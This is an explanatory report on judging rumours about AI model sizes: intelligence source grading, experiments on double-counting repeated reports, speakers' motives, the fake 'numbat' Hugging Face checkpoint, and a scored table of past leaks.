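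Most of Samet's captains expected the same pattern. In one task, they were told that a computer fault had erased one of a report's two grades, and they estimated the probability of each possible value for the missing grade. Ten of the 37 followed the manual and treated the remaining grade as no guide to the missing one. The other 27 thought a matching grade was most likely, such as a 3 for a report from a C source.

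This isn't necessarily a mistake. Samet points out that when an officer knows nothing about a report except who sent it, the report's chance of being true is the source's reliability. An implausible report can also give the officer a reason to doubt the source, as the invented post about a 5-trillion-parameter model did. Matching grades do harm when a reader treats them as two separate pieces of evidence. If an officer writes B2, and the only reason for the 2 is the B, a reader who gives weight to both counts the source's record twice.

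The captains also put probabilities on the combined grades, averaging 0.75 for an E1 report (confirmed information from an unreliable source) and 0.38 for an A5 report (improbable information from a reliable source). A drop of two letters lowered their estimates about as much as a drop of one number. When Samet asked which single grade they would rather know, 35 of the 37 chose the number.

The officers agreed closely on how to rank the combinations but much less on what each grade meant. Their probabilities for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. One officer may therefore write C ("fairly reliable") to mean that a report is somewhat more likely to be false than true, while a colleague reads it as odds of four to one in favour. Forecasters have the same problem when they call a leaker "fairly reliable" in conversation. Samet's sample was small, and he excluded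 12 of 49 officers for incoherent answers, so disagreement among officers in general may well have been wider.

In 2023 Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu reported that analysts who judged the same grades twice were less consistent when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1. This finding did not hold up in two larger experiments, with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. The earlier scoring method tended to show smaller errors for answers near 0 or 100, where matching grades such as A1 and E5 put them. With a scoring method that didn't have this tendency, people were most consistent when the grades were moderately mismatched, as in A3, and a reanalysis of the 2023 data gave the same result. The 2023 finding is therefore not a good reason to distrust assessments of a reliable source making an unlikely claim.

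The larger experiments also cast doubt on how much more the number matters than the letter. The analysts rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but they showed no clear preference when the mismatch was less extreme, and the members of the public showed no preference in either case. Samet's captains had a specific event to consider, an attack on a camp, while the later participants saw only the grades, which may explain the different results. Together, the studies provide no firm basis for saying how much weight people generally give to a source's record compared with the plausibility of its claim.

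Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that schemes like this one mask subjectivity in intelligence assessment when they should guide it. An officer's hunch, once recorded as "B2", looks like the result of a procedure. They want to replace rigid all-purpose scales with guidelines that depend on the context, including questions for analysts to ask about each item. Samet had earlier proposed giving each report a single probability of being true, based on everything known about it, including the source's record.

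Samet's proposal suits forecasters better because they need a probability and can later compare it with what happened. About 70 percent of the reports that an officer rates at 70 percent should turn out to be true. Samet also suggested rating a source's reliability separately for each kind of information it supplies. An AI leaker would then have separate records for model names, release dates and parameter counts, though for most leakers the parameter-count record would be empty.

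### What American sourcing rules ask for

The rules for analysis in the US intelligence agencies rely on written descriptions of sources. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the standards for finished analysis. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) lists five of them, which are that analysis should be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on the available sources, and consistent with a further set of "tradecraft standards". One of the tradecraft standards requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, such as a source's access, motives and possible bias. ICD 206, the companion directive on sourcing, covers how to cite sources and describes a "source summary statement", in which the analyst assesses the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together and identifies those that matter most to the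 conclusions.

For the Astra rumour, such a statement might read: "The figure seems to come from one anonymous account with no known access to OpenAI. Later articles repeat it without naming another source. None makes clear whether the figure means total or active parameters." A two-character code cannot include these details, and it grades only one report at a time. The statement covers all the evidence, so it is the natural place to mention that several articles share an origin.

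It is harder to establish whether written standards lead to better judgments. People who check reports against the tradecraft standards often disagree. In one test with hypothetical cases, individual raters were unreliable even after training, and the researchers advised using at least three per report. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* examines whether the standards can measure the quality of reasoning, starting with problems that have a known best solution. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) compares three tests that agencies have used and finds all of them imperfect: whether the analysis met the standards, whether it proved accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision. A forecaster can describe the sources for a parameter count perfectly and still get the number wrong.

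### Counting the same evidence twice

The best number in the Admiralty code, 1, is for information that other sources have confirmed. Samet asked what an officer should do when a few sources report the same highly improbable item. The answer depends on whether they learned it independently, so the grade is only as reliable as the officer's ability to spot a shared origin.

The economists Enke and Zimmermann measured that ability in a laboratory in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants made estimates from several pieces of information. Some groups received independent pieces, while others received pieces that overlapped, so anyone who took them all at face value would count some of the evidence more than once.

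Suppose one analyst estimates that a model has 8 trillion parameters, and three others, working separately, each estimate 2 trillion. The average of the four estimates is 3.5 trillion. Now suppose three news sites each publish the average of the first analyst's estimate and one of the others, which is 5 trillion. A reader who averages the first analyst's 8 trillion with the three published figures gets 5.75 trillion, because the 8 went into all four numbers. A reader who knows how the sites got their figures can correct for this by working out that the other estimates were each 2 trillion, since the average of 8 and 2 is 5.

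Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (no correction). Their appendix gives a median score of 0.68 for the 47 participants who received overlapping information and 0.05 for the 47 who received independent information. In the invented example, a reader with a score of 0.68 would answer about 5.0 trillion, much closer to the naive 5.75 trillion than to the correct 3.5 trillion.

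Higher stakes made almost no difference. Average earnings nearly doubled in two further groups of 47, but the median score with overlapping information was still 0.65. Simplifying the problem helped much more. In a less complex version, the median fell to 0.00, but individual scores varied even more than in the main experiment, so some participants were still far from the right answer.

According to its abstract, *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* found that most participants had the computational skills they needed but approached the problem in the wrong way once it became moderately complex. Drawing their attention to the correlation and the underlying independent signals had large effects on their beliefs. This suggests that trying harder is unlikely to help a forecaster much. Writing down who got the figure from whom before estimating anything makes the problem simpler.

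### One expert in four articles

News readers typically read several articles that agree and decide how convinced they are, seldom with numbers they can average. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments on this judgment, each with 240 American participants recruited online.

In the first experiment, two groups read four invented articles predicting that Japan's economy would continue to improve and one predicting that it would not. The four optimistic articles each cited a different expert for one group, but all cited the same expert for the other. A third group read only one optimistic article and the pessimistic one. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

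If the extra articles only repeat one expert, they should add nothing, and the second group should agree no more strongly than the third. In fact its average rating was 13 points higher. Four separate experts produced an increase of 15 points, barely more. The other experiments changed the topic or the procedure:

| Experiment | Increase from four separate sources | Increase from one source repeated four times |
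|---|---|---|
| 1. News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| 2. Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | 12 points | 11 points |
| 3. As 1, but participants identified the sources before giving their rating | 14 points | 11 points |
| 4. As 1, counting only participants who had said beforehand that separate sources are more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
| 5. News articles on a bear at a high school | 23 points | 4 points |

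Inattention doesn't explain the result. Participants were good at picking the cited experts out of a list, and in the first experiment those who identified every source correctly showed the same pattern. Nor does extra information explain it, since each supporting essay in the second experiment contained the same six facts.

The first three experiments are consistent with people discounting repetition slightly. Repetition was 2, 1 and 3 points less persuasive than separate sources, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in the third experiment became significant when Yousif and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings, and a replication gave the same result. In the fourth experiment the gap was 6 points, but the group of about 80 people was too small to distinguish no discount from a fairly large one. The evidence that people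 discount repetition too little is much stronger than the evidence that they don't discount it at all.

It is less clear why they discount it too little. Participants may have assumed that journalists check an expert's credentials before quoting them, in which case four journalists choosing the same expert would be some evidence that the expert is good. Goldman allowed for this kind of filtering. Yousif and colleagues wrote the student essays for the second experiment to rule this out, because students lack the expertise to check a claim, but concede that participants could still have assumed the students chose the most persuasive source. In the fourth experiment, half the participants said beforehand that separate sources were more believable, a third saw no difference and 16 percent preferred a shared source.

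Participants may also have doubted that the four experts were independent, since economists who forecast Japan's growth read the same official statistics and one another's work. If that is why participants gave four experts little more credit than one, part of the apparent error lies in how the experiment defined a true consensus. The bear experiment fits this explanation, because four students who each say they saw a bear are plainly four witnesses. In that experiment, repeating one student's account added only 4 points, while accounts from four students added 23. People can therefore discount repetition when it is obvious that only one person saw the event.

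Repetition from one source is also common outside the laboratory. Yousif and colleagues cite an analysis of blogs that deny climate change, in which more than 80 percent relied on a single primary source, a person who claimed expertise on polar bears but had done no relevant research.

### What carries over to claims about AI models

Participants in these experiments had an easier task than someone reading about a closed model. Every article named its expert in blue underlined text made to look like a link, and participants still gave repetition too much weight. Articles about an unreleased model may name no source or cite another article that names none. Forecasters have to find the shared origin before they can discount the repeated reports, so their errors could well be larger than those in the experiments.

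Different claims about models resemble different experiments. Any user of OpenAI's Codex could have seen the name "gpt-6.2-astra" in their own usage statistics, just as any student could have seen the bear, so readers probably find it natural to ask who actually saw it. A parameter count seems more like an economic forecast, which knowledgeable people reach by analysis, so four articles giving the same figure can look like four analyses. But an engineer who works on the model can see the count directly. Asking how many people in the chain could have seen the number themselves treats the count as something observed, and participants handled claims of that kind well. This question might help forecasters, but that is a guess based on one experiment.

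Figures such as the score of 0.68 and the 13-point increase don't apply to other settings, because they depend on the task, the rating scale and the people tested, who were army captains, intelligence analysts, paid laboratory participants and online workers. Practised forecasters may do better, but expertise doesn't guarantee that. Professional analysts and members of the public gave broadly similar answers in the experiments on Admiralty grades.

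The experimenters also knew how their sources overlapped, and a forecaster may not. Enke and Zimmermann could therefore calculate the correct estimate and score every answer against it. Yousif and colleagues had decided which articles shared an expert, so they didn't need to know whether Japan's economy would grow. A forecaster may never learn a model's size or where the rumour about it began, and so may get no feedback on either judgment.

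Some forecasters now have language models read the news for them, and we can't tell from experiments on people whether a model makes the same mistake. Forecasters can easily test this by reusing the design of the first Japan experiment. They can give the model one article that cites a source, then four that cite the same source, then four that cite separate sources, and compare the probabilities it returns over repeated runs. If the second set raises the probability about as much as the third, they should remove duplicate reports before the model sees them.

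All of these experiments on repetition test for only one error, giving repeated evidence too much weight. People who have learned to distrust rumours may make the opposite error and dismiss every later report as a copy, even when its source learned the information independently.

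## Case reports on motives: who spreads claims and what they gain

Some reports that look like copies or sales pitches are neither. To identify them, a forecaster needs to know who is making the claim, whether that person wants the figure to be high or low, whether they could know the real figure, and what happens to them if the claim is wrong.

### When an interested speaker is still informative

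Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such statements can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things.

Suppose a model is equally likely to have any size from 0 to 10 trillion parameters. An executive knows the size and wants a forecaster's estimate to be 1 trillion above it, and the forecaster knows about this bias. Any exact number the executive gives is useless, because if the forecaster believed it, the executive would add 1 trillion. If the forecaster subtracted 1 trillion to compensate, the executive would add 2 trillion, and so on.

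Vaguer claims can still be informative. Suppose the executive calls a model "small" if it has less than 3 trillion parameters and "large" otherwise. The forecaster takes the middle of each range, so "small" produces an estimate of 1.5 trillion and "large" one of 6.5 trillion. An executive whose model has exactly 3 trillion parameters wants the forecaster to estimate 4 trillion, which is equally far from both. If the model is smaller, "small" produces the estimate closer to what the executive wants, and if it is bigger, "large" does, so the executive has no reason to lie.

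The more the executive wants to exaggerate, the less the forecaster can learn:

| How far above the truth the executive wants the estimate | Ranges the executive can credibly distinguish, in trillions |
|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 0–1.3, 1.3–4.7 and 4.7–10 |
| 1 trillion | 0–3 and 3–10 |
| 2 trillion | 0–1 and 1–10 |
| 2.5 trillion or more | none |

These are the best cases. If the forecaster ignores everything the executive says, the executive has no reason to say anything meaningful, and the forecaster learns nothing from them.

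In each row with more than one range, the lowest range is the narrowest. An executive who wants his model to sound large gives a forecaster more information by calling it small than by calling it large. Suppose he would call his model bigger than a competitor's with probability 0.9 if it is bigger and 0.6 if it is smaller. His claim then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the forecaster's probability that the model is bigger from 0.5 to 0.6. Suppose also that he would admit to having the smaller model with probability 0.2 if it is smaller, and would say so by mistake with probability 0.02 if it is bigger. The admission then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the forecaster's probability that the model is smaller from 0.5 to 0.91.

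All of this assumes that the forecaster knows which way the speaker leans. With parameter counts that is often unclear.

### Developers and their staff

A developer's leaders can find out any fact about their own model. They may gain from making it seem larger or smaller than it is, because a huge model suggests ambition to investors, while a small one that performs just as well suggests skill and low running costs. They also choose what a figure covers, so they can mislead without saying anything false.

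Suppose a developer announces that a model cost $10 million to train, based on 4 million chip-hours at a rental price of $2.50 each. A rival replies that the developer owns 40,000 chips, which at $30,000 each would have cost $1.2 billion. Both statements can be true. The training run would have occupied all those chips for only 100 hours, and the developer presumably used them the rest of the time for experiments, other models and customers. The $10 million figure is the one to use for the price of repeating the final run, while the $1.2 billion figure is a better guide to what it takes to become a company that can do it. Someone who wants the developer to look efficient will quote the $10 million, and someone who wants it to look like a big spender will quote the $1.2 billion.

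A false boast on social media may cause a company's leaders a little embarrassment, but a false statement in an S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, can bring lawsuits. In *AI #193*, the blogger thezvi quotes a revised version of Anthropic's S-1, in which the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The risk of lawsuits gives this warning some weight, but it isn't quite a statement against Anthropic's interest. Companies include warnings in these filings partly so that shareholders can't complain later, and investors may take this one as a boast. The word "may" also makes it very hard to refute.

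Employees often know less than outsiders assume, since someone who prepares training data may have no reason to learn the parameter count. Those who own shares gain when the company looks strong, while those who left on bad terms may want it to look weak. Employees can be fired for talking to a reporter, so most stay quiet, and an unauthorised leak deserves more weight than a claim made at no risk. But companies authorise some leaks, and readers can rarely tell which ones.

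When a leak is accidental, there is no leaker whose motives need weighing. In March 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's content management system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The documents included drafts of a blog post that described a new model as larger and more intelligent than the company's Opus models. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model and called it "a step change".

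Although nobody selected those drafts to impress the people who found them, someone at Anthropic wrote them to impress customers, so the passage about dramatically higher test scores deserves no more belief than it would in a published announcement. Anthropic also warned in the drafts that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and would be expensive to use. A company that wants customers has little reason to make that up, so the warning is better evidence of a large model than the praise is. It is still imperfect evidence, because a high price can also suggest quality.

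The drafts came in two versions that differed only in the model's name, Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. Anthropic told Fortune that these were early drafts, and The Decoder inferred that the company was choosing between two names. The subtitle of the Capybara version supports this, because it still called the model Claude Mythos, as if someone had replaced the name and missed a line. A suspicious reader might instead see an attempt to trace leaks, which companies can do by giving each recipient a slightly different text.

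### Rivals, suppliers and officials

A rival executive who wants a competitor's model to look bad could overstate its size, to make the competitor's lead look like the result of spending, or understate it, to make the model look unimpressive. Musk's figure for the size of Claude Opus may therefore be biased in either direction.

Rivals can also spread a rumour without asserting it. Late in 2026, a rumour spread over a weekend that an AI model had broken the encryption the internet depends on. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, remarked that he had heard rumours about it, according to ynet's *כולם חשבו שה-AI פיצח את ההצפנה של האינטרנט. ואז הגיעה האמת*. His remark could be true even if the rumour was false, so he risked nothing by making it. Anyone who treated him as a second source was counting the same rumour twice, because he had said only that he had heard it.

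Anthropic then published four theoretical papers. New, unreleased versions of Claude had helped find a better method for solving some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The method works only under theoretical conditions far from practice and needs enormous computing power. So the rumour was badly exaggerated, but it was based on a real result.

Chip suppliers and cloud companies know what a customer ordered and sometimes when it arrived, but they usually don't know how the customer divided the chips between training, experiments and serving users. A supplier gains when buyers believe that better models need more chips. But it prefers a low number when the question is whether restricted chips reached a banned customer, because a high one could bring an investigation. Its statements about the same developer can therefore be biased upward on one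 question and downward on the other.

Automatic traces, such as the "claude-fable-5-5" entry from Azure's catalogue, don't have this problem, because nobody is trying to persuade anyone. But they rarely reveal anything about a model's size.

Government officials may have intelligence that no one else has, but they also have policies to defend. An official who wants stricter export controls gains from a high estimate of the chips a foreign developer has smuggled in, while one who wants to show that the controls work gains from a low estimate. Outsiders can't easily expose an error when the evidence is secret, so a forecaster should give more credit to an official who releases a document or gives a figure that is awkward for their own side.

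### Analysts and reporters

Analysts who sell subscriptions need to offer something that customers can't get for free, and an exact parameter count serves that purpose better than an honest range from 2 to 10 trillion. Some of these analysts have contacts at suppliers, and others work from the same public prices as everyone else. A wrong parameter count won't lose them customers if nobody can check it. An analyst who publishes the calculation behind an estimate takes a bigger risk and deserves more trust, even if the resulting range is wide.

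Reporters gain from being first, but mistakes can lead to corrections and lost contacts, with consequences that vary by outlet. Many protect themselves by putting the exciting version in the headline and the doubts further down. 凤凰网's *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026), published on 3 November, stated in its headline that a 14-trillion-parameter Anthropic model had leaked. It admitted that nobody had independently verified the files only well down the article, after a long series of admiring posts about animations made with the unreleased Fable 5.5. A reader who saw only the headline would have taken the size as fact, while the outlet could answer objections by pointing to the caveat in the text.

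### Anonymous accounts, pseudonyms and jokes

People who post anonymously lose very little when a claim fails, because they can abandon the account. They lose more when the account has a following or when anyone can check the claim. At the end of October, the X account ChrisGPT, which had spread the 10-trillion figure for GPT-6 Astra, reported finding the name "Claude Mythos 5.5" in hidden page titles and image descriptions on Anthropic's website, according to 凤凰网. Other people could look for the same text in web archives, which makes this report more credible than the Astra figure from the same account.

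Anonymous posters benefit in more varied ways than companies do. In May 2026, a repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face imitated an OpenAI tool and installed data-stealing software on Windows computers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The criminals are suspected of inflating that number to make the repository look trustworthy, so a high download count is poor corroboration.

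Other uploaders just want a record. The person behind *vacuum-16t* posted a "model" with 16.5 trillion parameters, all zero, to top Hugging Face's size ranking and mock labs that boast about size. Another user posted an empty model with 19 trillion parameters. Aleem complained in *Irresponsible* that this abused the ranking. Someone defending the upload replied that the criticism was fair but that the abuse was the point, since a parameter count reflects only the shapes a file declares.

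Jokes can look like leaks. In June 2026, Reddit users invented an enormous model from the French developer Mistral, with 30 trillion parameters, 256 experts and a context window of a million tokens. *le chaton fat the model too fat to be true* (2026) describes how the fake specifications used the vocabulary of real launches. Mistral's chief executive joined in, posting "It's actually le gros chaton", and his company got a weekend of free attention. A forecaster who treats every statement by a developer's leader as confirmation would have recorded the invented model as real.

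Developers themselves sometimes release models under pseudonyms. In March 2026 a model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, with a stated size of 1 trillion parameters and no named maker. NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* explains that companies do this to get feedback uninfluenced by their brand and to fix faults before they put their name to a model. A developer gains little by lying about size in such a test, but it also has no reputation at stake if the figure is wrong.

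Some users attributed Hunter Alpha to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. One of them argued that its training data ended in May 2025, which matched early reports about DeepSeek's next model. Those reports were unconfirmed, so the match supported the attribution only as far as the reports were reliable. Another user thought the model was too weak to be DeepSeek's.

### The numbat files

The files behind 凤凰网's headline came from a Hugging Face account called burner22, a name that suggests its owner meant to discard it. In *numbat*, burner22 described the files as a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) from late in the pre-training of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model. According to the description, the model is a mixture of experts with about 14 trillion parameters and 1,224 experts, of which 48 plus one shared expert process each token. The weights supposedly filled 772 files totalling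 7.72 terabytes. burner22 also posted working code, a tokenizer and roughly the last 400 steps of a training log, and told readers not to ask about the source.

Hugging Face's counter showed 6.8 trillion parameters, less than half the number in the description. The gap probably comes from how the site counts parameters, not from a forger's mistake. The files store most weights in four bits each, so a byte holds two of them, but the site lists whole bytes among the repository's number formats and seems to have counted each byte as one parameter. If so, the 6.8 trillion bytes would hold 13.6 trillion weights, close to the stated 14 trillion. For *vacuum-16t*, whose uploader declared a true four-bit format, the site counted all 16.5 trillion parameters in 8.25 terabytes.

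Neither number is evidence of where the files came from. According to the uploader of *vacuum-16t*, Hugging Face adds up the shapes declared at the start of each file without reading the weights.

Under the heading "Why believe this?", burner22 gave four reasons. To see how little they add, a forecaster can ask how likely each would be if the files were real and if a competent forger had made them. The probabilities here are only illustrative:

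| Reason given | If genuine | If forged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "numbat" is a real Anthropic codename | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| The architecture is what one would expect | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| The numbers obey the rules of the four-bit format | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| File sizes, counts and index agree | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

Multiplied together, the factors for the four reasons roughly double the odds that this upload is genuine. If one in a thousand anonymous uploads of this sort were genuine, a reader who accepted all four should put the chance for this one at about two in a thousand.

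The codename was the best of the four, but it was already public by November, so a forger could have copied it. On 31 March Anthropic had accidentally released source code for its programming tool Claude Code. The company confirmed the leak to Fortune (2026), which reported that no model weights were exposed. burner22 quoted a comment from that code about removing a section "when we launch numbat". By the end of April, News Anyway's *Inside Anthropic's Race to Contain the Leak of the Code Behind Claude* (2026), whose writer claims to be Claude, had also listed the name.

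The second reason is circular, because a forger would design the architecture to match what people expected. The last two concern internal consistency, but a program that writes files in a given format can also calculate the sizes and write the index, so the files will be consistent whatever numbers it puts in them.

Forging the files required storage, time and knowledge of published file formats, but no training run. The uploader of *vacuum-16t* had to send less than a megabyte, because Hugging Face transfers identical blocks only once. Random numbers would take much longer to upload unless the forger repeated them, but uploading them would still cost very little compared with training a model.

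Output that only a trained model could produce, such as fluent text, would have been better evidence. Few readers could run that test, since by burner22's own account it takes about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips just to hold the weights. But they didn't need it to disprove the story, because Kiến Thức reported that people could regenerate the contents from the file names, and nobody could recover trained weights from a list of names. A program that turns each name into a stream of random-looking numbers would easily explain the match.

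That refutes the claim that the files were a trained Anthropic model, but the size of Anthropic's next model is still unknown. A forger with no inside knowledge could have picked 14 trillion because it sounded right, and might still be close to the real number. Forecasters who raised their estimates because of the files should return to their earlier estimates, not conclude that the model must be smaller.

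Burner22's motive is unknown. Following the instructions meant loading the files with a setting that lets code from the repository run on the user's computer. The criminals behind the fake OpenAI tool also relied on people running a downloaded script. The similarity doesn't show that burner22's code was harmful, but it is a good reason not to run such code to find out.

There was much better evidence of where the March leaks came from, even before Anthropic commented. People found the drafts in the company's content system and the source code in its software package. Anyone can open a Hugging Face account, but a forger would have had to break into Anthropic's systems to put the files there.

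### Motive does not show that a claim is false

The computer scientist Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, thinks we should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies say until someone can verify it independently. *Against credulous AI hype* treats model releases as advertising aimed at customers and investors, but adds that this does not make everything in them false.

The second position fits the probabilities better. If a company would make a boast whether or not it was true, the boast is no evidence either way. A boast is evidence against itself only if the company is more likely to make it when it is false. That can happen, for instance if a company talks about size only when its test results are poor, but the fact that a company has something to sell isn't enough to show this.

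Newport's rule also works better for claims that outsiders can test. He was writing about what Mythos can do, which outsiders can test once they have access. If a developer did state a parameter count, outsiders might never be able to verify it, so a forecaster who waited for verification would discard a figure from the people who know it best. It is better to ask what the developer would have said if the number had been different, and whether stating a false number would have harmed the developer.

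After the encryption papers appeared, critics accused Anthropic of encouraging the panic for nearly two weeks, and one said the company wanted regulation that would limit competition. Even if they were right about the motive, that didn't show whether the mathematics was sound. CIRG, a review group, examined the findings and concluded that the attack posed no practical threat to the current standards, but warned that others might improve it.

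## How often past claims were later borne out

A forecaster can also check how often similar past claims turned out to be true, since motives alone can't settle whether a claim is true. The share of those claims that later evidence confirmed is their base rate of confirmation. To estimate it, a forecaster needs a list of past claims that includes the false ones, and a rule for scoring them.

### Sixteen claims and their outcomes

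The table covers August 2021 to November 2026. Each row holds a single claim, so the August 2026 item about GPT-6 Astra takes up three rows. A claim counts as confirmed or refuted only if the developer, an inspection or events settled it.

| Date | Claim | Where it came from | Later evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | GPT-4 will have about 100 trillion parameters | Chief executive of a chip company | OpenAI's chief executive denied it | Refuted |
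| About September 2021 | GPT-4 will handle only text | OpenAI's chief executive | GPT-4 could process images | Refuted |
| About September 2021 | GPT-4 won't be much bigger than GPT-3 | OpenAI's chief executive | Analysts reported a far larger model, and OpenAI gave no figure | Unresolved |
| July 2023 | GPT-4 is a mixture of experts with more than 1 trillion parameters | Paid analysts | OpenAI gave no figure | Unresolved |
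| August 2025 | Grok 5 will be out by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | No release by January 2026 | Refuted |
| November 2025 | Grok 5 has 6 trillion parameters | X account, apparently repeating Musk | No outside check | Unresolved |
| March 2026 | Anthropic has a new model called Claude Mythos | Drafts left open to the public | Anthropic confirmed a new model and later released Mythos models | Confirmed |
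| 10 August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra is GPT-6 | X account | OpenAI used the name at launch | Confirmed |
| 10 August 2026 | Astra will come out in August | X account | It came out on 3 September | Refuted |
| 10 August 2026 | Astra has 10 trillion parameters | X account | OpenAI gave no figure | Unresolved |
| 31 August 2026 | Astra may come out "next Thursday" | Unnamed sources | It came out on Thursday 3 September | Ambiguous |
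| 31 August 2026 | An OpenAI model called Bel has 10 trillion parameters | X accounts | None | Unresolved |
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.5 exists | Entry in a cloud catalogue | The version on sale in mid-November was 5.2 | Unresolved |
| End of October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.5 exists | X account, citing hidden text on Anthropic's website | The version released in November was 5.2 | Unresolved |
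| By 1 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra exists | Users' own usage statistics | OpenAI announced it on 17 November | Confirmed |
| November 2026 | Files on Hugging Face are a trained Anthropic model with 14 trillion parameters | Anonymous uploader | People could regenerate the contents from the file names | Refuted |

Some of these claims were hard to score. The "next Thursday" claim comes from 凤凰网's *ChatGPT新模型Bel被曝预训练完成，参数高达10万亿* (2026), which was published on a Monday. If the writer was repeating someone who spoke at the weekend, it meant 3 September and was exactly right. Counted from the day of publication, it could mean 10 September. The two claims about version 5.5 remain open, even though Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the versions Anthropic released on 9 November were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

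### The 100-trillion rumour

The oldest claim in the table came from Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the AI chip company Cerebras. In August 2021, Wired quoted him as saying that, from talking to OpenAI, he expected GPT-4 to have about 100 trillion parameters, some 570 times as many as GPT-3.

In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, a blogger admits to having helped spread the figure. The blogger's September 2021 article put it in the headline but left out Feldman's "about". Feldman had also said that the model wouldn't be ready for "several years", which the article changed to "a few years". The blogger later thought that "about" and "several years" should both have been warnings, because they suggested that OpenAI hadn't yet built the model and that Feldman might even have been describing a later one.

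Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the figure soon afterwards in an online question session, after asking participants to keep his answers private. The blogger published the denial in April 2022. That article drew about 200,000 views, twice as many as the original, yet the rumour spread furthest after ChatGPT appeared at the end of the year, when the evidence against it was easiest to find. Two images comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 received 5 million views on Twitter. Few people who shared such images seem to have traced the number to the original article, which carried a correction. The number of posts therefore reflected interest in ChatGPT, not GPT-4's size.

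Altman's other remarks at the session proved less reliable than his denial. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast from early 2023, cites participants' reports that he said GPT-4 would handle only text, be not much bigger than GPT-3, use much more compute and have a longer context window. The forecast combined the remark about size with research on the best model size for a given amount of training compute, and estimated that GPT-4 would have about 200 billion parameters.

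GPT-4 could process images, so Altman had described the unfinished model wrongly on at least one point. If the analysts who later put it above 1 trillion parameters are right, the forecast was also too low by a factor of at least 5. Altman's denial of an extreme size deserved more weight than his description of the model, because a chief executive can rule out an extreme size long before engineers settle the real one.

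### GPT-4 after its release

People now most often quote GPT-4's size as 1.8 trillion parameters, in a mixture of experts. The figure reached the public through the programmer George Hotz, the research firm SemiAnalysis and, later, slides from the chipmaker Nvidia. A reader could easily take these for three independent sources.

Hotz didn't work at OpenAI, so he could only have known the figure secondhand. SemiAnalysis published its account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, in July 2023. Patel and Wong (2023) say they gathered information "from many sources", but the free part of the article names none of them. It describes GPT-4 as larger than 1 trillion parameters and sparse, as any mixture of experts is. Only subscribers can see the detailed figures.

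The free part also contains an argument that anyone can check. A dense model has to load every parameter from memory to produce each token. Patel and Wong calculate that eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can't do this quickly enough to run a dense model with 1 trillion parameters at 33 tokens a second, a speed that would satisfy even very fast readers. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips, for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, so they conclude that the model must be sparse.

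However, that argument assumes the model's size. A model with more than 1 trillion parameters would have to be sparse to run that fast, but by the same calculation eight H100s could serve a dense model of about 300 billion parameters. The evidence for "more than 1 trillion" still comes from the unnamed sources, who may include the people who told Hotz.

Nvidia's slides would be independent evidence if its staff had learned the model's size from OpenAI or from working on OpenAI's systems, which is quite possible for a chip supplier. But the slides came after the SemiAnalysis report had circulated, and an engineer who needs a large model to demonstrate a chip could use a public figure without caring whether it is exact. A supplier that knew a customer's secret would also have a reason not to publish it.

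Copying and inside knowledge would both produce the matching number, so it doesn't help decide between them. By the formula for copied reports, an 80 percent chance of copying means the slides should multiply the odds by at most 1.25. A little of that increase might still be justified, because Nvidia's engineers would probably have noticed a figure that was wildly wrong.

OpenAI hasn't commented on the claim about GPT-4's size, but it has become background knowledge anyway. In August 2026, 凤凰网 compared the rumoured Bel in passing to "trillion-parameter GPT-4", without saying that the size was unconfirmed.

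### A leak of public remarks

On 5 January 2026 Julian Goldie, a consultant on search-engine rankings, posted on X about a "Grok 5 leak". According to the supposed leak, xAI's next model would have 6 trillion parameters and a context window of 1.5 million tokens, and would be trained on 200,000 chips. His post included a clip from a YouTube channel with an AI-generated host. IBTimes UK then covered the story in an article titled *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large*.

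That article also reproduces an X post from 15 November 2025, seven weeks earlier, that gives the same 6 trillion parameters for Grok 5 and 3 trillion for Grok 4. The number apparently comes from Musk, who had discussed Grok 5 at a Baron Capital investment conference. If so, the X user, the YouTube channel, Goldie and the news site were all repeating one public statement by the head of the company, not a leak.

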